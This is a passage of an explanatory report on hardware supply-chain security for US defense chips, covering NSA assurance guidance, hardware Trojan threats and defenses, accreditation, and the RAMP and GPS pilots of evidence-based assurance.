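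Suppose a program is developing an ASIC that compresses and encrypts video in a small reconnaissance drone. Losing the drones would hurt, but commanders have other ways to see the battlefield, so the chip needs LoA1. The contractor's design team is accredited, but the program wants a process newer than 12 nm and has permission to use an unaccredited American foundry and packager.

Rambus and PQShield describe NSA's protections only in outline, so the drone examples fill in the steps with common engineering practice.

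### Altered design software

An adversary could give the drone's designers a tampered copy of their design software that adds a circuit when it converts their code into a layout. NSA counts any network connected to the internet as easy access, so if the designers download their software over one, the program has to consider this attack even at LoA1.

The LoA1 report covers design software, protected environments for design work, the repositories that store design files, and role-based access controls, which let people change only what their jobs require. In the drone program, the engineers who write the chip's code could not install or alter the design software, and the administrators who install it could not edit the chip's code. The administrators would also compare each software copy's digital fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file, with the one published by the software's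 maker. If anyone had altered the file, the fingerprints would not match.

The contractor could also check what the software produces. Equivalence-checking software compares the engineers' code with the netlist and tries to prove that both give the same outputs for every input. Unlike simulation, it should therefore find a hidden circuit triggered by one rare signal. A separate check then compares the netlist with the finished layout. These checks are more convincing if the checking software comes from a different company, because an adversary would have to tamper with both products.

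The design contractor does most of this work. It would keep the software versions and fingerprints, the access logs, and the results of each check, and the program office could require copies through the contract.

Some attacks would still get through. If someone altered the software at the company that makes it, the published fingerprint would match the altered version. Equivalence checking might catch a circuit added by that software, but not if the circuit only leaks information through the chip's power use and never changes an output. The check would also miss a hidden function that an insider put in the engineers' code, because the netlist would match the code.

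### Licensed circuit blocks

PQShield reports that the catalog treats third-party IP as untrusted, so somebody has to verify each block independently. It says the catalog also lists source-code audits and sandboxing, which isolates a block so that it can reach only the data it needs. PQShield predicts that the guidance will steer chipmakers toward "proven, audited providers", a shift it stands to gain from because it licenses cryptographic circuit designs.

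NSA had already published a process for reviewing third-party IP at each of the three levels, starting with LoA1 in December 2022. IC News' *NSA releases reports on protecting microelectronics from adversaries* covered the LoA1 process as part of a set of reports on FPGAs. The process is meant to find Trojans, and an ASIC team can probably use much of it too, because the code for a circuit block is much the same for either kind of chip.

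The drone's ASIC might use a licensed memory controller, which moves video in and out of memory. A reviewer would read the controller's code and look for logic that its documented functions don't need. Circuits that stay inactive throughout testing deserve a closer look, since a Trojan designed to avoid discovery would behave that way. The contractor could instead choose a block that someone has already reviewed or write its own, though writing one would take longer and could introduce new mistakes.

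If none of these is practical, the contractor could isolate the memory controller with a hardware filter that stops it from reading the part of the chip that holds the encryption keys. The controller would still handle the video, so a Trojan inside it could corrupt or drop frames.

The reviewer should not work for the block's seller or for the team that chose it. A JFAC laboratory might help. The contractor would keep a fingerprint of the exact version reviewed, the reviewer's findings, and a record of how the designers dealt with each finding. If the seller later issues an update, the old review no longer covers the whole block.

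Sellers often make this work harder. Oberg (2024), in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*, complains that sellers often supply designs without any security evidence, which leaves the customer to produce it. Some also refuse to hand over readable code. NSA's FPGA guides deal with "soft" IP, which arrives as code, but ASIC designers also license "hard" blocks, which arrive as finished layouts. A reviewer can reconstruct the logic from a layout, but that takes much more work than reading code, and a small hidden circuit is easy to miss in either form.

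### Altered masks and wafers

The contractor cannot protect the layout file after tapeout just by checking its fingerprint, because the manufacturer has good reasons to change the file. For example, the manufacturer may add filler shapes to keep each layer flat and adjust other shapes so that they print correctly. An adversary could hide a change among these adjustments.

According to PQShield, the LoA1 report includes reconciliation checks on the layout after tapeout to make sure that defenses against side-channel analysis are still there. To reconcile the drone chip's layout, engineers would compare the file used to make the masks with the one the designers sent and account for every difference. A new transistor would be harder to explain than filler shapes that connect to nothing.

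The contractor needs the foundry's cooperation because the foundry holds the final file and may regard its adjustments as trade secrets. The foundry might let the contractor's engineers run the comparison at the plant without removing the file. The contractor would then keep the fingerprints of both files and the list of explained differences.

This check does not cover the physical masks or the wafers. The contractor could have a laboratory take apart a few sample chips, as DARPA's TRUST program did, to look for an altered mask. But if an adversary altered only one wafer in a batch of 25, and the laboratory took one chip from each of two randomly chosen wafers, it would have an 8 percent chance of sampling the altered wafer. Using an accredited mask shop and foundry would make such tampering harder, but the program in this example has already decided against an accredited foundry.

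The drone program also does not have to counter process changes that make chips wear out early, because NSA considers them only at LoA3.

### Packaging and testing

The companies that finish the drone's chips could swap dies, pass faulty ones or load the wrong encryption keys. Rambus reports that the LoA1 guidance covers planning for verification and testing, and PQShield mentions controls over test equipment. These might include locking the test program so that an operator cannot skip a test, and keeping the equipment off the internet.

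To guard against swapped dies, the foundry could store a serial number in each die before the wafers leave the plant. The contractor would read the numbers after packaging and look for any that were missing, repeated or unknown. However, a counterfeiter could copy a plain number. A safer method would be to give each die a secret key, which it would use to answer a random question from the contractor's equipment. A copied answer would not work the next time because the question would be different.

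The contractor could also retest some of the packaged chips in its own laboratory, using tests that the outside company has never seen. This would help expose a test house that passes failed chips. Another option is to send the wafers to an accredited packager and tester, whose custody records would cover those steps.

The packager and test house produce most of the evidence: the results for each die, the version of the test program, and a record of the dies they destroyed. The contractor has to compare these with the foundry's list and account for any missing dies.

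A matching identity shows that a die came from the foundry, but not that the foundry built it correctly. Testing rarely reveals a hidden function.

### What accreditation counts for

NSA's guidance leaves the rule on accredited suppliers in place. According to Rambus, the LoA1 report recommends additional validation unless accredited suppliers carry out all development and manufacturing. A program can also add checks it considers necessary when all its suppliers are accredited.

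Accreditation can therefore replace extra checks only for the steps it covers. The program could accept much of the drone design team's work without additional validation because the team is accredited, but it needs to validate the work of the foundry and packager, which are not.

NSA's criteria for the three levels help explain why accreditation matters so much at LoA1. An attack that needs help from a cleared employee at an accredited plant belongs at LoA2 or above. The same attack at the drone's unaccredited foundry might need only an uncleared technician, which would place it at LoA1.

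Clearances are less useful against attacks through an internet-connected network, and at LoA3, where NSA already assumes a disloyal cleared insider. NSA will probably give accreditation less weight when it publishes the LoA3 guide for ASICs.

Even at LoA1, it is unclear when accredited suppliers have carried out the "entire" effort, because DMEA does not accredit the writing of design software or the licensing of circuit blocks. Read literally, the recommendation would require extra validation for almost every modern ASIC. That may be stricter than NSA intended, but extra validation would be sensible for licensed blocks, since a cleared engineer can add a bad block to a chip as easily as an uncleared one.

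### Whether programs must follow the guidance

NSA's guidance is not binding in itself. NSA wrote in 2022 that programs "should" use the guide for their level and that they can put the protections in their program protection plans. The LoA1 report lets programs choose among several options, which does not fit PQShield's claim that it "mandates" certain checks and forces engineers to follow best practice.

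The rule on accredited suppliers is binding because it comes from Instruction 5200.44, not from NSA. A program that ignored NSA's advice but used accredited suppliers throughout would break no rule. Contractors have to follow that advice only if the program office writes it into their contracts. For the drone, the office might require the contractor to run an equivalence check on every version of the netlist and provide a copy of the results.

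The department's 2025 instruction on microelectronics may give the guides more influence, because it directs the research and engineering office to develop and promote best practices and to develop methods for evidence-based assurance (DoD, 2025). Promoting a practice is weaker than requiring it, but a program that wants to justify using an unaccredited foundry needs a recognized way to show that it has dealt with the threats, and the LoA1 report provides one.

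### How FPGAs change the work

NSA published its FPGA guides much earlier, starting with LoA1 in December 2022, followed by LoA2 in February 2023 and LoA3 that June. It made what it calls "minor updates" to the LoA1 guide in May 2024 and added more general security guidance for FPGAs in January 2025.

The LoA2 and LoA3 guides cover the same ten threats, so the main difference between those levels is how strong the protections have to be. At LoA1, a program can ignore the possibility that an adversary changed a whole family of FPGAs while the manufacturer was designing it. That attack would probably require access inside the manufacturer that is hard to get, and the altered chips would go to every customer.

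The threats fall into three groups, according to what the program is doing at the time:

| Task | Threats include |
|---|---|
| Buying the part | A known weakness in the FPGA; a malicious counterfeit; a change to the FPGA family during its design |
| Designing its function | Interference with the design work; a bad licensed block; a doctored copy of the design software |
| Loading and assembling | Interference with assembly or with loading the keys; a swapped configuration file; a compromised single-board computer |

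The threats in the middle row closely resemble the design threats to an ASIC. An engineer who writes code for an FPGA also uses design software and licensed blocks, so access controls, code reviews and equivalence checks are useful here too.

The other two rows differ because the program does not commission the chip. A military buyer can hardly ask to inspect the masks or reconcile the layout of a part that the manufacturer sells to everyone, so the program concentrates on what it can control: which part it buys, whether that part is genuine and what goes into it.

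If the drone used an FPGA instead of an ASIC, the contractor would first look up published weaknesses in the models it was considering. It would then buy from the manufacturer or an authorized distributor, since an unknown dealer might sell counterfeits. Some FPGAs carry a factory-installed identity that the contractor's equipment can check. For other models, the contractor could compare the markings and electrical behavior of a few parts with those of known good ones.

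The contractor next has to protect the configuration file. It could store a secret key in the FPGA and use the same key to calculate a code that goes with the file. Each time the drone starts, the FPGA would recalculate the code and refuse to load the file if the codes did not match. An adversary who swapped the file would need the key to produce a matching code. The protection therefore depends on the person who loads the keys, so NSA treats interference with keying as a separate threat.

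The NSA guide for LoA2 includes checklists and data requirements for the records the contractor keeps as it does this work. For the drone's FPGA, those records might show where each part came from, who loaded its key and which version of the file it received.

None of these steps verifies the silicon itself. If the manufacturer's own chip contains a hidden function, a genuine part with the correct configuration file will contain it too. Using an FPGA spares the program from checking a custom chip's masks and wafers, but the program has to trust a manufacturing process it cannot inspect.

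### Guides still unpublished in late 2026

In *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, Jamison (2026) reported that NSA plans three ASIC guides, one for each level. In November 2026, NSA's official list of 14 reports included the ASIC threat catalog and the ASIC guide for LoA1, but not those for LoA2 and LoA3. NSA had published its LoA2 guide for FPGAs less than three months after the one for LoA1. At the same pace, an ASIC guide for LoA2 would have appeared by mid-November.

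The list also contained no guide for other COTS parts, such as ordinary processors and memory chips. NSA designed the levels for custom components, among which it counts FPGAs, so a catalog processor does not fit neatly into them. The guides therefore leave out most of the chips in modern weapons. Programs still have to manage the risks of these parts under Instruction 5200.44, but without an NSA guide that sorts the threats by level.

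A program without a guide can try to write its own. IC News reports that NSA published the process it used to develop the FPGA threats and protections so that other teams could repeat it for other kinds of chips. An ASIC program at LoA2 or LoA3 could start with the threats already in the 2026 catalog and rate each one by NSA's five criteria.

NSA's LoA3 guide for FPGAs could also help protect the bomber's targeting ASIC, which needs the same level of assurance. The guide's advice on protecting design work and the separate LoA3 process for reviewing third-party IP should apply to the ASIC with few changes. But NSA wrote neither for a program that orders its own masks and wafers.

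## Collecting design and manufacturing data as evidence

The protections in NSA's guides produce records, such as equivalence-check results or a packager's list of destroyed dies. In 2019 Lisa Porter, then the Defense Department's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the department should use such data to decide how far to trust a chip, whichever foundry made it. In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, Porter called the trusted-foundry model outdated but accepted that accredited foundries still met an important need on older processes.

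Porter took the argument from network security. For more than a decade, many organizations had tried to build a secure perimeter around their computers, which left the data inside very exposed to anyone who got through. Most specialists have since moved to "zero trust", in which they assume that intruders are already on the network and that staff will make mistakes. On this view, a guarded fab with cleared workers has the same weakness as a network perimeter.

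Porter also argued that old technology is itself a security problem. She said that moving from 130 nm to 10 nm improves performance five to ten times. Accredited foundries could not offer the newest processes, but her comparison starts from a very old one, since accredited customers could already order 32 nm chips in 2017.

The analogy with networks is weaker in one respect, because a company can monitor its own network but the department has to ask a foundry for records of the foundry's work. Porter hoped commercial demand would help, since carmakers, telecom companies and medical device makers face similar threats and might want similar evidence. The department also started with a narrower goal than using "any foundry". The new program she announced aimed, in part, to use data to make export-controlled designs in ordinary commercial plants in the United States.

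The department called the method Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance (MQA). It involves checking a chip's integrity using data recorded during its design and manufacture.

### What the records could reveal

Chipmakers already log their work in great detail because small variations can ruin a chip. When a batch of wafers fails, engineers need to know which machines processed it, when, and with what settings. Coleman describes quantifiable assurance as an additional, independent set of checks on this data. Analysts doing these checks look for signs of tampering instead of ordinary defects.

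Coleman's examples cover unexpected delays, overproduction, process control, and place-and-route, in which design software positions and wires the circuits. The table adds other records that design teams, mask shops and fabs commonly keep.

| Record | Who keeps it | What an analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Design verification results | Design team | A test that someone skipped, or logic that no test ever switched on |
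| Layout comparison | Design team and foundry | A change between the layout the designers sent and the one used for the masks |
| Mask records | Mask shop and fab | An extra mask, or a repair that nobody can explain |
| Wafer counts | Fab | Chips made without the customer's permission |
| Time between steps | Fab | A gap in which someone could have tampered with the wafers |
| Process settings | Fab | A lot that the fab treated differently from others |
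| Test results | Fab and test house | Dies that behave unlike the rest of the lot |

Counting wafers helps protect secrecy as well as integrity, because anyone who makes an unauthorized wafer has chips to study or sell. Other logs can support the count. The machine that prints each layer exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time and records every exposure. If a wafer needs 80 exposures per layer, a lot of 25 wafers needs 2,000 per layer. An extra wafer would add 80 exposures to every layer, so a thief would have to falsify the log dozens of times to hide it.

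Delays and process settings are useful only in comparison with other lots. A four-hour wait may be normal before one step but very unusual before another. A defense program that orders a single lot has no earlier ones to compare it with, so the foundry would have to provide typical figures from commercial lots on the same process, and its other customers might object.

Comparing lots also cannot reveal a change that affects all of them. If an adversary altered a mask before the fab made the first wafer, every lot would carry the alteration and have the same history. The analyst would have to find the change in the layout comparison or the mask records.

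The amount of data depends on the factory. Coleman considers the method best suited to modern, highly automated fabs and expects it to add little at old plants with no automation. It therefore works best for the advanced processes that are hardest to get from an accredited supplier.

### An illustration: one lot of 25 wafers

In a hypothetical example, a commercial fab in the United States makes 25 wafers of an encryption chip for a military radio. The program's analyst begins with the design. The contractor ran every planned test, and the equivalence check passed on the final netlist. The layout used for the masks differs from the contractor's only in filler shapes and the usual printing corrections. The mask shop found a defect in one mask, made a replacement, and recorded that it had destroyed the original.

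The fab started the lot with 25 wafers, broke one and shipped 24. The machine settings for the lot match those for commercial lots on the same process. But the lot waited 31 hours before the first layer of metal wiring, while other lots wait two to six hours. The lithography machine's log for that layer also has 80 more exposures than 25 wafers need.

The 31 hours may have an innocent explanation. The machine may have printed the pattern on one wafer slightly out of line, so technicians had to strip off the light-sensitive coating and print it again. This is a routine repair, but on a weekend they would have had to wait for an engineer's approval. Alternatively, a technician working for an adversary could have used the time to reprint the wafer with a substitute mask, whose wiring turned spare transistors into a hidden circuit.

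A genuine repair and a substituted mask would both explain the delay and the extra exposures, so the analyst needs other records to tell them apart. If the repair was genuine, the fab's measurements should show the misalignment, and the machine's log should show the same mask both times. The analyst would also check whether any mask shop had made a substitute mask for this design. Test results might help, because a hidden circuit could draw a little more current, but the effect of a small circuit would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation.

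If the records conflict, the program can discard the wafer, losing about 4 percent of the lot, or have a laboratory take apart some of the wafer's chips. The conflict makes the laboratory's work much more useful, because the log shows which wafer is suspect and nobody has to pick samples at random.

A hostile technician who can edit the logs could make the delay look innocent, but would have to change the alignment measurements, the mask log and perhaps the mask shop's records so that they all agreed. This is a good reason to compare several kinds of record. Comparing them doesn't help if the foundry's managers are working with the adversary, because they could falsify all of the fab's records.

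False alarms are a more common problem. A modern process has roughly a thousand steps. If software flagged the longest 0.1% of waits at each step, the average lot would produce about one alarm even if nobody had tampered with it. Analysts therefore need help from the fab's engineers, who can explain most oddities.

### The military GPS receiver

The department's Military GPS User Equipment program had to develop a version of this approach because it could not get the chip it needed under the normal rules. The program wanted a small, low-power receiver card for M-code, a stronger, encrypted GPS signal that is harder to jam or fake, and the card needed a new ASIC. No accredited foundry, and no foundry that complied with the arms-export rules, had a process that could meet the performance requirements. The program and its vendors studied other designs, other technologies and lower requirements,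 but found no workable alternative.

Instruction 5200.44 required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon's acquisition office denied the program's requests for relief. The program then developed its own plan to counter the threats at a commercial foundry and discussed it with JFAC, DARPA, Sandia National Laboratories and others. The under secretary in charge of the acquisition office approved the plan and cited it as a pilot for the rest of the department. According to Coleman, more than 80 percent of the plan overlaps with the department's draft LoA1 guidance for custom chips, and the experience led directly to quantifiable assurance.

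The arms-export rules were a separate obstacle because they restrict who may see a military design. The program argued that the rules should not apply to a chip whose military features cannot be revealed until someone loads them after manufacture. It helped obtain a clarification of the rules, published in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the vendors' chips, as manufactured, were not subject to them.

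Leaving out the military features keeps them secret from the foundry, much as keeping a design in an FPGA's configuration file does. It doesn't prevent the foundry from altering the chip, so the program still needed its other measures to protect integrity.

Getting past both obstacles took more than two years, and the program did not ask for bids until December 2019. In August 2023 its contractors were still designing and verifying their chips. By then GlobalFoundries had an accredited 14 nm-generation process, which had not existed when the program began looking. Coleman concludes that the case shows commercial foundries can meet defense requirements. The program had shown that a program could get permission to use a commercial foundry, but it had not yet manufactured the chips, so it had not shown that the evidence would reveal tampering.

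The program had mixed success in collecting design data. Vendors could provide the chip's code and verification results with relatively little effort. The program also required them to hand over all other design information and share it with JFAC, but nondisclosure agreements and licensing terms hindered this. The design databases arrived without some critical third-party blocks. Engineers can check a design independently by rebuilding it from its source files and comparing the result with the vendor's, but they can't do this properly if parts are missing.

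Companies changed during the work, which further complicated the contracts and data rights. The data was not in a standard form. Coleman recommends that contracts state what a delivery must contain for the government to accept it. Otherwise, a vendor could deliver an incomplete database and still claim to have met the contract.

### The effort to write a standard

The department began moving toward quantifiable assurance in July 2020. Congress had told it to set security standards for the chip supply chain by January 1, 2021, less than six months later. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the research office had missed the deadline and was still writing standards for custom chips. Officials blamed the lack of time, the pandemic and the departure of key staff.

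The research office had wanted the Navy's center at Crane, Indiana, which was running several prototype projects, to lead the work jointly with NSA, which would analyze the threats. In April 2021 the head of NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined because NSA could not expand its work quickly enough. The Inspector General recommended that the department find the resources for NSA or give the job to someone else.

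In August 2022 a department official still described quantifiable assurance as a proposed method that nobody had "verified or validated". Rink (2022) reported in *DoD Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance* that the research office had recently formed a red team to look for weaknesses in the method, the draft standards and the pilots. The draft had reached revision 4.0 that April.

### The RAMP pilot

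RAMP (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes) was the department's most significant test of the method. Microsoft won its first contract for the work in October 2020, according to ExecutiveBiz. It led the project and ran the chip-design software in its government cloud. Microsoft's *Bringing commercial innovations in chip design to national security* names 14 collaborators, including the contractors BAE Systems and Raytheon, the foundries Intel and GlobalFoundries, and several design-software companies.

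The second phase had two purposes: to try out the cloud for designing defense chips, and to find the faults in the draft standard. The contractors made three chips:

- a digital microprocessor for use in space, designed by BAE
- a chip called N-Path, also from BAE, which combined analog and digital circuits
- a digital transceiver from Raytheon, designed as a chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others.

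Design began in November 2021. The teams sent their finished layouts to the foundries by December 2022, and the foundries completed the wafers in May 2023. Two of the designs used Intel 16 and one used GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, 12LP, which DMEA accredited during the pilot. Phase two was due to end in August 2023.

The pilot was deliberately limited. The teams tested only the LoA1 requirements, only on custom chips, and used only data that the companies already produced. They worked to version 3.0 of the draft standard, although a newer revision came out five months after they started. They also left out packaging, which Coleman's panel considered a high risk to integrity. The panel rated mask making and wafer fabrication, which the pilot did cover, medium to low.

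### What the pilot found

Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data that the government requested. Coleman reports that the companies already recorded all of it routinely, except the country of origin. This supports the central assumption behind quantifiable assurance, that a commercial company can provide the evidence without changing how it makes chips.

The companies still had to do extra work. They did not normally examine licensed circuit blocks for signs of tampering, and the foundries had to extract their manufacturing data and put it into a form outsiders could use. Coleman attributes most of the added effort to the novelty of the pilot and expects it to fall for later designs, especially with automation. The first design review took the longest, and later deliveries went faster once the companies had set up their procedures. But the panel wanted to know how much the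 process would cost a program and how long it would take.

Each company used its own format and level of detail, so reviewers had to interpret each delivery differently. They worked by hand and mostly looked at one requirement at a time. Coleman sees great promise in comparing records, as with the 31-hour delay, but the reviewers found this very difficult without software. They wanted, for example, to compare the verification files for licensed blocks with the plan of the chip. If the plan showed 40 blocks and the files covered 39, nobody had verified the remaining block.

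Licenses caused trouble again, although less than in the GPS program. Under the licenses for third-party blocks, the teams could share some data only with named people. Some design-software companies also required a nondisclosure agreement before anyone could see the output of their tools, which reviewers need to verify a design. With three chips and a small group of reviewers, the participants could negotiate these permissions individually. Coleman doubted that this would work for many programs at once.

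The pilot also exposed problems in the designs or their records. Coleman lists "inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities, and gaps" in the design data, without saying how many there were or how serious they were. A Raytheon executive quoted in a Microsoft promotional post said the method had uncovered several opportunities to secure the company's design. These accounts suggest that the reviews found things the normal process had missed, but not necessarily that they could find a Trojan a skilled adversary had tried to hide.

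A weakness is much cheaper to fix before the foundry makes the masks. If a reviewer had found one in January 2023, a month after the last layout went out, the contractor might have had to pay for new masks and wafers. The teams adjusted the delivery schedule to match the normal stages of chip design, which do not always coincide with the department's formal reviews. Coleman warned that a late discovery could still seriously affect a program's cost and schedule.

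As of August 2023, reviewers had completed a preliminary assessment of the design data. The foundries had shown that they could deliver records of the wafers' manufacture, but reviewers were still analyzing those records, so the result for design was stronger. Reviewers expected commercially available data to meet the minimum LoA1 requirements, pending a risk analysis by JFAC.

The department had few people on this work. According to figures in Coleman's review, the department's pilot programs, including RAMP and the packaging program SHIP, had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff, with government employees making up less than one. The wider assurance work under T&AM, the department's research program for secure chips, had 215, though Coleman could not determine how many were developing quantifiable assurance.

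### What followed RAMP

Coleman's panel considered the method promising but still a prototype, and asked the department to speed up the pilots. The RAMP team was already automating the formatting and searching of data, and JFAC and the Navy were writing instructions to help reviewers reach consistent conclusions. The Navy expected permission to use the cloud system in early 2024. Coleman also suggested using machine learning for some of the analysis, such as checking where each chip sits within the area that a mask prints.

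The Department of Defense's June 2025 instruction on microelectronics uses the broader term "evidence-based assurance" and does not mention quantifiable assurance. That evidence can include factory data. The department also requires its organizations to keep the records they create under the instruction. This could be valuable for a weapon that serves for decades, because investigators could check a chip's manufacturing history if the chip failed.

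JFAC had planned to put the lessons from RAMP into a best-practices guide. The LoA1 guide for ASICs came out in August 2026, more than five years after Congress's deadline for standards. According to Rambus, it includes acceptance criteria for design data, which should help with one of the problems the GPS program had. The guide mainly covers single-die packages, so it leaves open some questions about a chiplet like Raytheon's.

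In October 2026, the chip-technology company Arteris announced another $3.3 million from T&AM for a project with BAE and the processor designer SiFive. Design & Reuse's *Arteris Wins Funding to Expand Hardware Design Supply Chain Security Assurance* describes a repeatable way to check whether designers have built and connected licensed blocks securely. Arteris's system links each entry in a public list of common hardware weaknesses to a security requirement for the block, and then to the test results that show whether the block meets it.

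If sellers supplied such evidence with their blocks, each customer would have less to work out alone. The results would also arrive in a consistent form, which RAMP's reviewers lacked. A list of known weaknesses is less useful against a Trojan designed to be unlike any of them. The project also does not cover manufacturing.

The industry had not settled on a common method by March 2026, when the organizers of a GOMACTech conference panel described current ways of integrating licensed blocks securely as "inefficient and incomplete". They pointed to an emerging standard, IEEE P3164, as an alternative, but warned that adversaries could study it too.

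Funding may become a larger constraint. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows T&AM's two budget lines falling from a combined $934 million in fiscal 2025 to $682 million in 2026, with a request for $208 million in 2027. The two lines also pay for packaging, radiation-hardened chips and training, and assurance is one of the program's seven areas of work. The end of RAMP-C, which helped customers try out Intel's newest process, may explain some of the reduction, and the department could fund assurance through other lines. If it spreads the cut evenly across T&AM, assurance would lose about 70 percent of its funding in a year, as programs start trying to use the new guidance.

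## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A program that has collected design and factory records still has to decide whether they justify using the chip. The Department of Defense at first wanted to settle this for every program by comparing the new method, quantifiable assurance, with accreditation. In October 2020 the DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of the department's planned move from a "Trusted Foundry" model to a "Zero-Trust" one. Officials later told the Inspector General in a letter that they could not plan the move until someone had proved that quantifiable assurance gave protection "equal to or greater than" that of the Trusted Foundry model.

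### The dispute over proof

In a July 2022 passage that Coleman reprints, the Senate Armed Services Committee objected that proving any security model was fundamentally difficult. It feared that the Defense Department had created an "insurmountable hurdle" that discouraged a proper comparison of the risks.

The committee had a point, because nobody has measured how much protection accreditation gives. Clearances and custody records work largely by discouraging tampering, and there is no count of the attacks they deterred. A red team could plant altered circuits in some test designs and count how many the data reviewers caught. That would measure how well reviewers find the kinds of alteration the red team thought of, but there would be no comparable figure for accreditation.

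The committee was also too optimistic about commercial practice. It noted that chip companies already use such data to make millions of chips a day with high yields, and was confident that the department could develop something similar at a bearable cost. But high yields show that a fab is good at finding accidental defects, while a saboteur would try to make a change that doesn't affect yield.

Some in the defense industry also doubted the zero trust approach. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) calls zero trust for hardware an unproven concept with unknown costs and effectiveness. It also questions the comparison with computer networks. Network operators can cut off an infected machine and carry on because a network has many paths for delivering the same service, but a chip program often has only one foundry and one set of masks, neither of which it can easily quarantine.

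NDIA adds that engineers cannot test a chip for every unintended function an attacker might use, and that monitoring a supplier does not guarantee supply. It recommends researching zero trust while keeping accreditation. Two of the paper's eleven main authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which holds the main Trusted contract and had an interest in keeping the program. NDIA's point about testing is sound, but it does not support accreditation, which does not involve testing for unintended functions either.

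### The 2023 review

The committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review. It wanted examples of similar standards in industry and abroad, a map of the available data, lessons from the military GPS program, and a formal threat model for judging each method.

Coleman assembled a panel of 27 experts, including herself, from government, defense contractors, chip companies and universities. They split into five groups, covering quantifiable assurance, standards, threats, the Trusted Foundry and implementation. The full panel met four times in person and heard briefings, some classified, from DMEA, GlobalFoundries, Intel, Qualcomm and others. The Navy's acquisition staff declined to take part. The report, dated August 3, 2023, gives the panel's consensus.

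The panel rejected the name "quantifiable assurance", finding that people can evaluate assurance using evidence and analysis but cannot measure it. NDIA had suggested models that would give a system an assurance score between 0 and 1, with a range that probably contains the true value. Such a score would need a probability for each kind of attack. Coleman found that the department's RAMP pilot lacked these probabilities and so treated all threats as equally risky.

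The panel also concluded that the department did not have to choose between accreditation and data. It found that the Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets. The program assumes, but does not verify, that good commercial practice keeps the chip intact. The panel said that one can reasonably assume that cleared workers have not subverted the process, but cannot prove it.

Data has the opposite weakness. If a radio's encryption chip has a classified layout, only people with clearances may see it, however much data the factory collects. But factory data could reveal that one of those people had made an unexplained change. The panel therefore wanted the most sensitive programs to use both methods. It acknowledged that the data method was less mature but thought this was no excuse for doing nothing.

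### Risk at each stage

The panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, given the protections then available. It considered the consequences of an alteration high at every stage, so integrity risk varies only with the likelihood of an alteration. "Program" means that this likelihood depends mainly on the defense program's decisions.

| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Integrity risk | Secrecy risk |
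|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Program | Program | Program |
| Design | High | High | Program |
| Verification | Medium | Medium-high | Program |
| Mask making | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing the finished silicon | High | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and software | High | High | Program |
| Integration into the system | Program | Program | Program |
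| Operation and maintenance | Program | Program | Program |

The panel concluded that the department had concentrated on guarding the two safest stages and had done little about the most exposed ones. It also saw an opportunity, because defense contractors do much of the design and configuration work and the department can set rules for that work through their contracts. The department has much less influence over a commercial fab, where the panel thought it needed influence least.

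The panel wanted to stop giving priority to extra security for masks and wafers, but it also asked for adequate funding for DMEA and told programs to keep using the Trusted Foundry for secrecy. That advice was a little narrower than Breaking Defense's report that the panel wanted more investment in quantifiable assurance and less in the Trusted Foundry.

The panel described accreditation too narrowly in places. It wrote in one comparison that the Trusted Foundry covers only fabrication, but in a later finding that Trusted flows also protect design and packaging. The first description fits the GlobalFoundries contract, but DMEA's wider program also accredits design houses, packagers and testers, so it covers some of the stages that the panel rated high.

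### How far to trust the low rating for fabs

The panel gave two main reasons for its low rating. Modern fabs are highly automated and measure their wafers constantly, so it would be extremely difficult for an adversary to alter a chip or the process undetected. The fabs also protect their customers' designs so closely that almost any other target would be easier to attack.

These are reasonable arguments, but the rating is still expert judgment. The panel's public slides cite no experiment in which someone tried to get a change through a modern fab undetected, and no record of past attempts. Officials from NSA, Sandia National Laboratories and the Pentagon's intelligence office gave classified briefings, which may have contained better evidence.

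Eleven of the 27 panelists worked for companies. Four of those companies, Microsoft, Intel, Raytheon and Synopsys, had taken part in RAMP, the main pilot the panel was assessing. Intel also stood to gain if the department decided that commercial fabs needed few extra controls. IBM, which also had a panelist, sells security services for Trusted work, so the companies did not all have the same commercial interests. GlobalFoundries had no panelist, but one of its directors, Ezra Hall, briefed the panel. Hall also co-wrote the NDIA paper.

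The government members, who had less obvious reasons to favor commercial fabs, joined the consensus. They included NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering and a supply-chain security specialist from the Navy's center at Crane.

The Defense Science Board judged fabrication differently in 2005, giving mask making the same "very high risk" rating as design. Automation since then may explain some of the difference, but a mask shop still receives the chip's complete geometry.

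Glum, a board member of the Potomac Institute, defended accreditation in 2024. He argued that it covers integrity and supply as well as secrecy, and that the name "Trusted Foundry" is misleading because the program includes far more than foundries. He also pointed out that in more than 15 years, no known malicious part had come from an accredited supplier.

That record is encouraging, but its value depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for tampering. Accreditation doesn't involve taking chips apart, and a well-made hidden circuit might do nothing until an adversary needed it. The record would be stronger evidence if laboratories had regularly inspected accredited chips and published how many they inspected. The record also doesn't show that accreditation made the difference, because there is no comparable figure for unaccredited suppliers.

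Chesebrough took a similar position in October 2023, two months after the review. In the slides, Chesebrough describes accreditation as the current standard for confidentiality, which fits the panel's view, but also writes that an accredited chain of custody "provides assurance of integrity". The chain of custody does provide some assurance of integrity, but its records do not cover the circuit itself.

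The low rating is also limited to digital custom chips on processes newer than about 12 nm, while almost all accredited foundry processes are older. An old plant where technicians carry wafers between machines could be much easier to tamper with. The panel also seems to have assumed that the fab's managers are honest.

The panel's ranking is more convincing than its individual ratings. A design passes through many companies and networks before it reaches the foundry, and packagers handle loose dies that someone could swap, so it makes sense to spend additional money on securing design and packaging. The "low" rating for fabrication records the panel's opinion that an attack was unlikely, and a program should not treat it as a measured probability.

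### What a sample of chips can show

Some parts of the problem can be calculated. Suppose a program buys 100,000 chips in one lot, and a laboratory can take a chip apart and detect any alteration with certainty. The inspection destroys the chip, so the program wants to know how few it can inspect and still have enough evidence.

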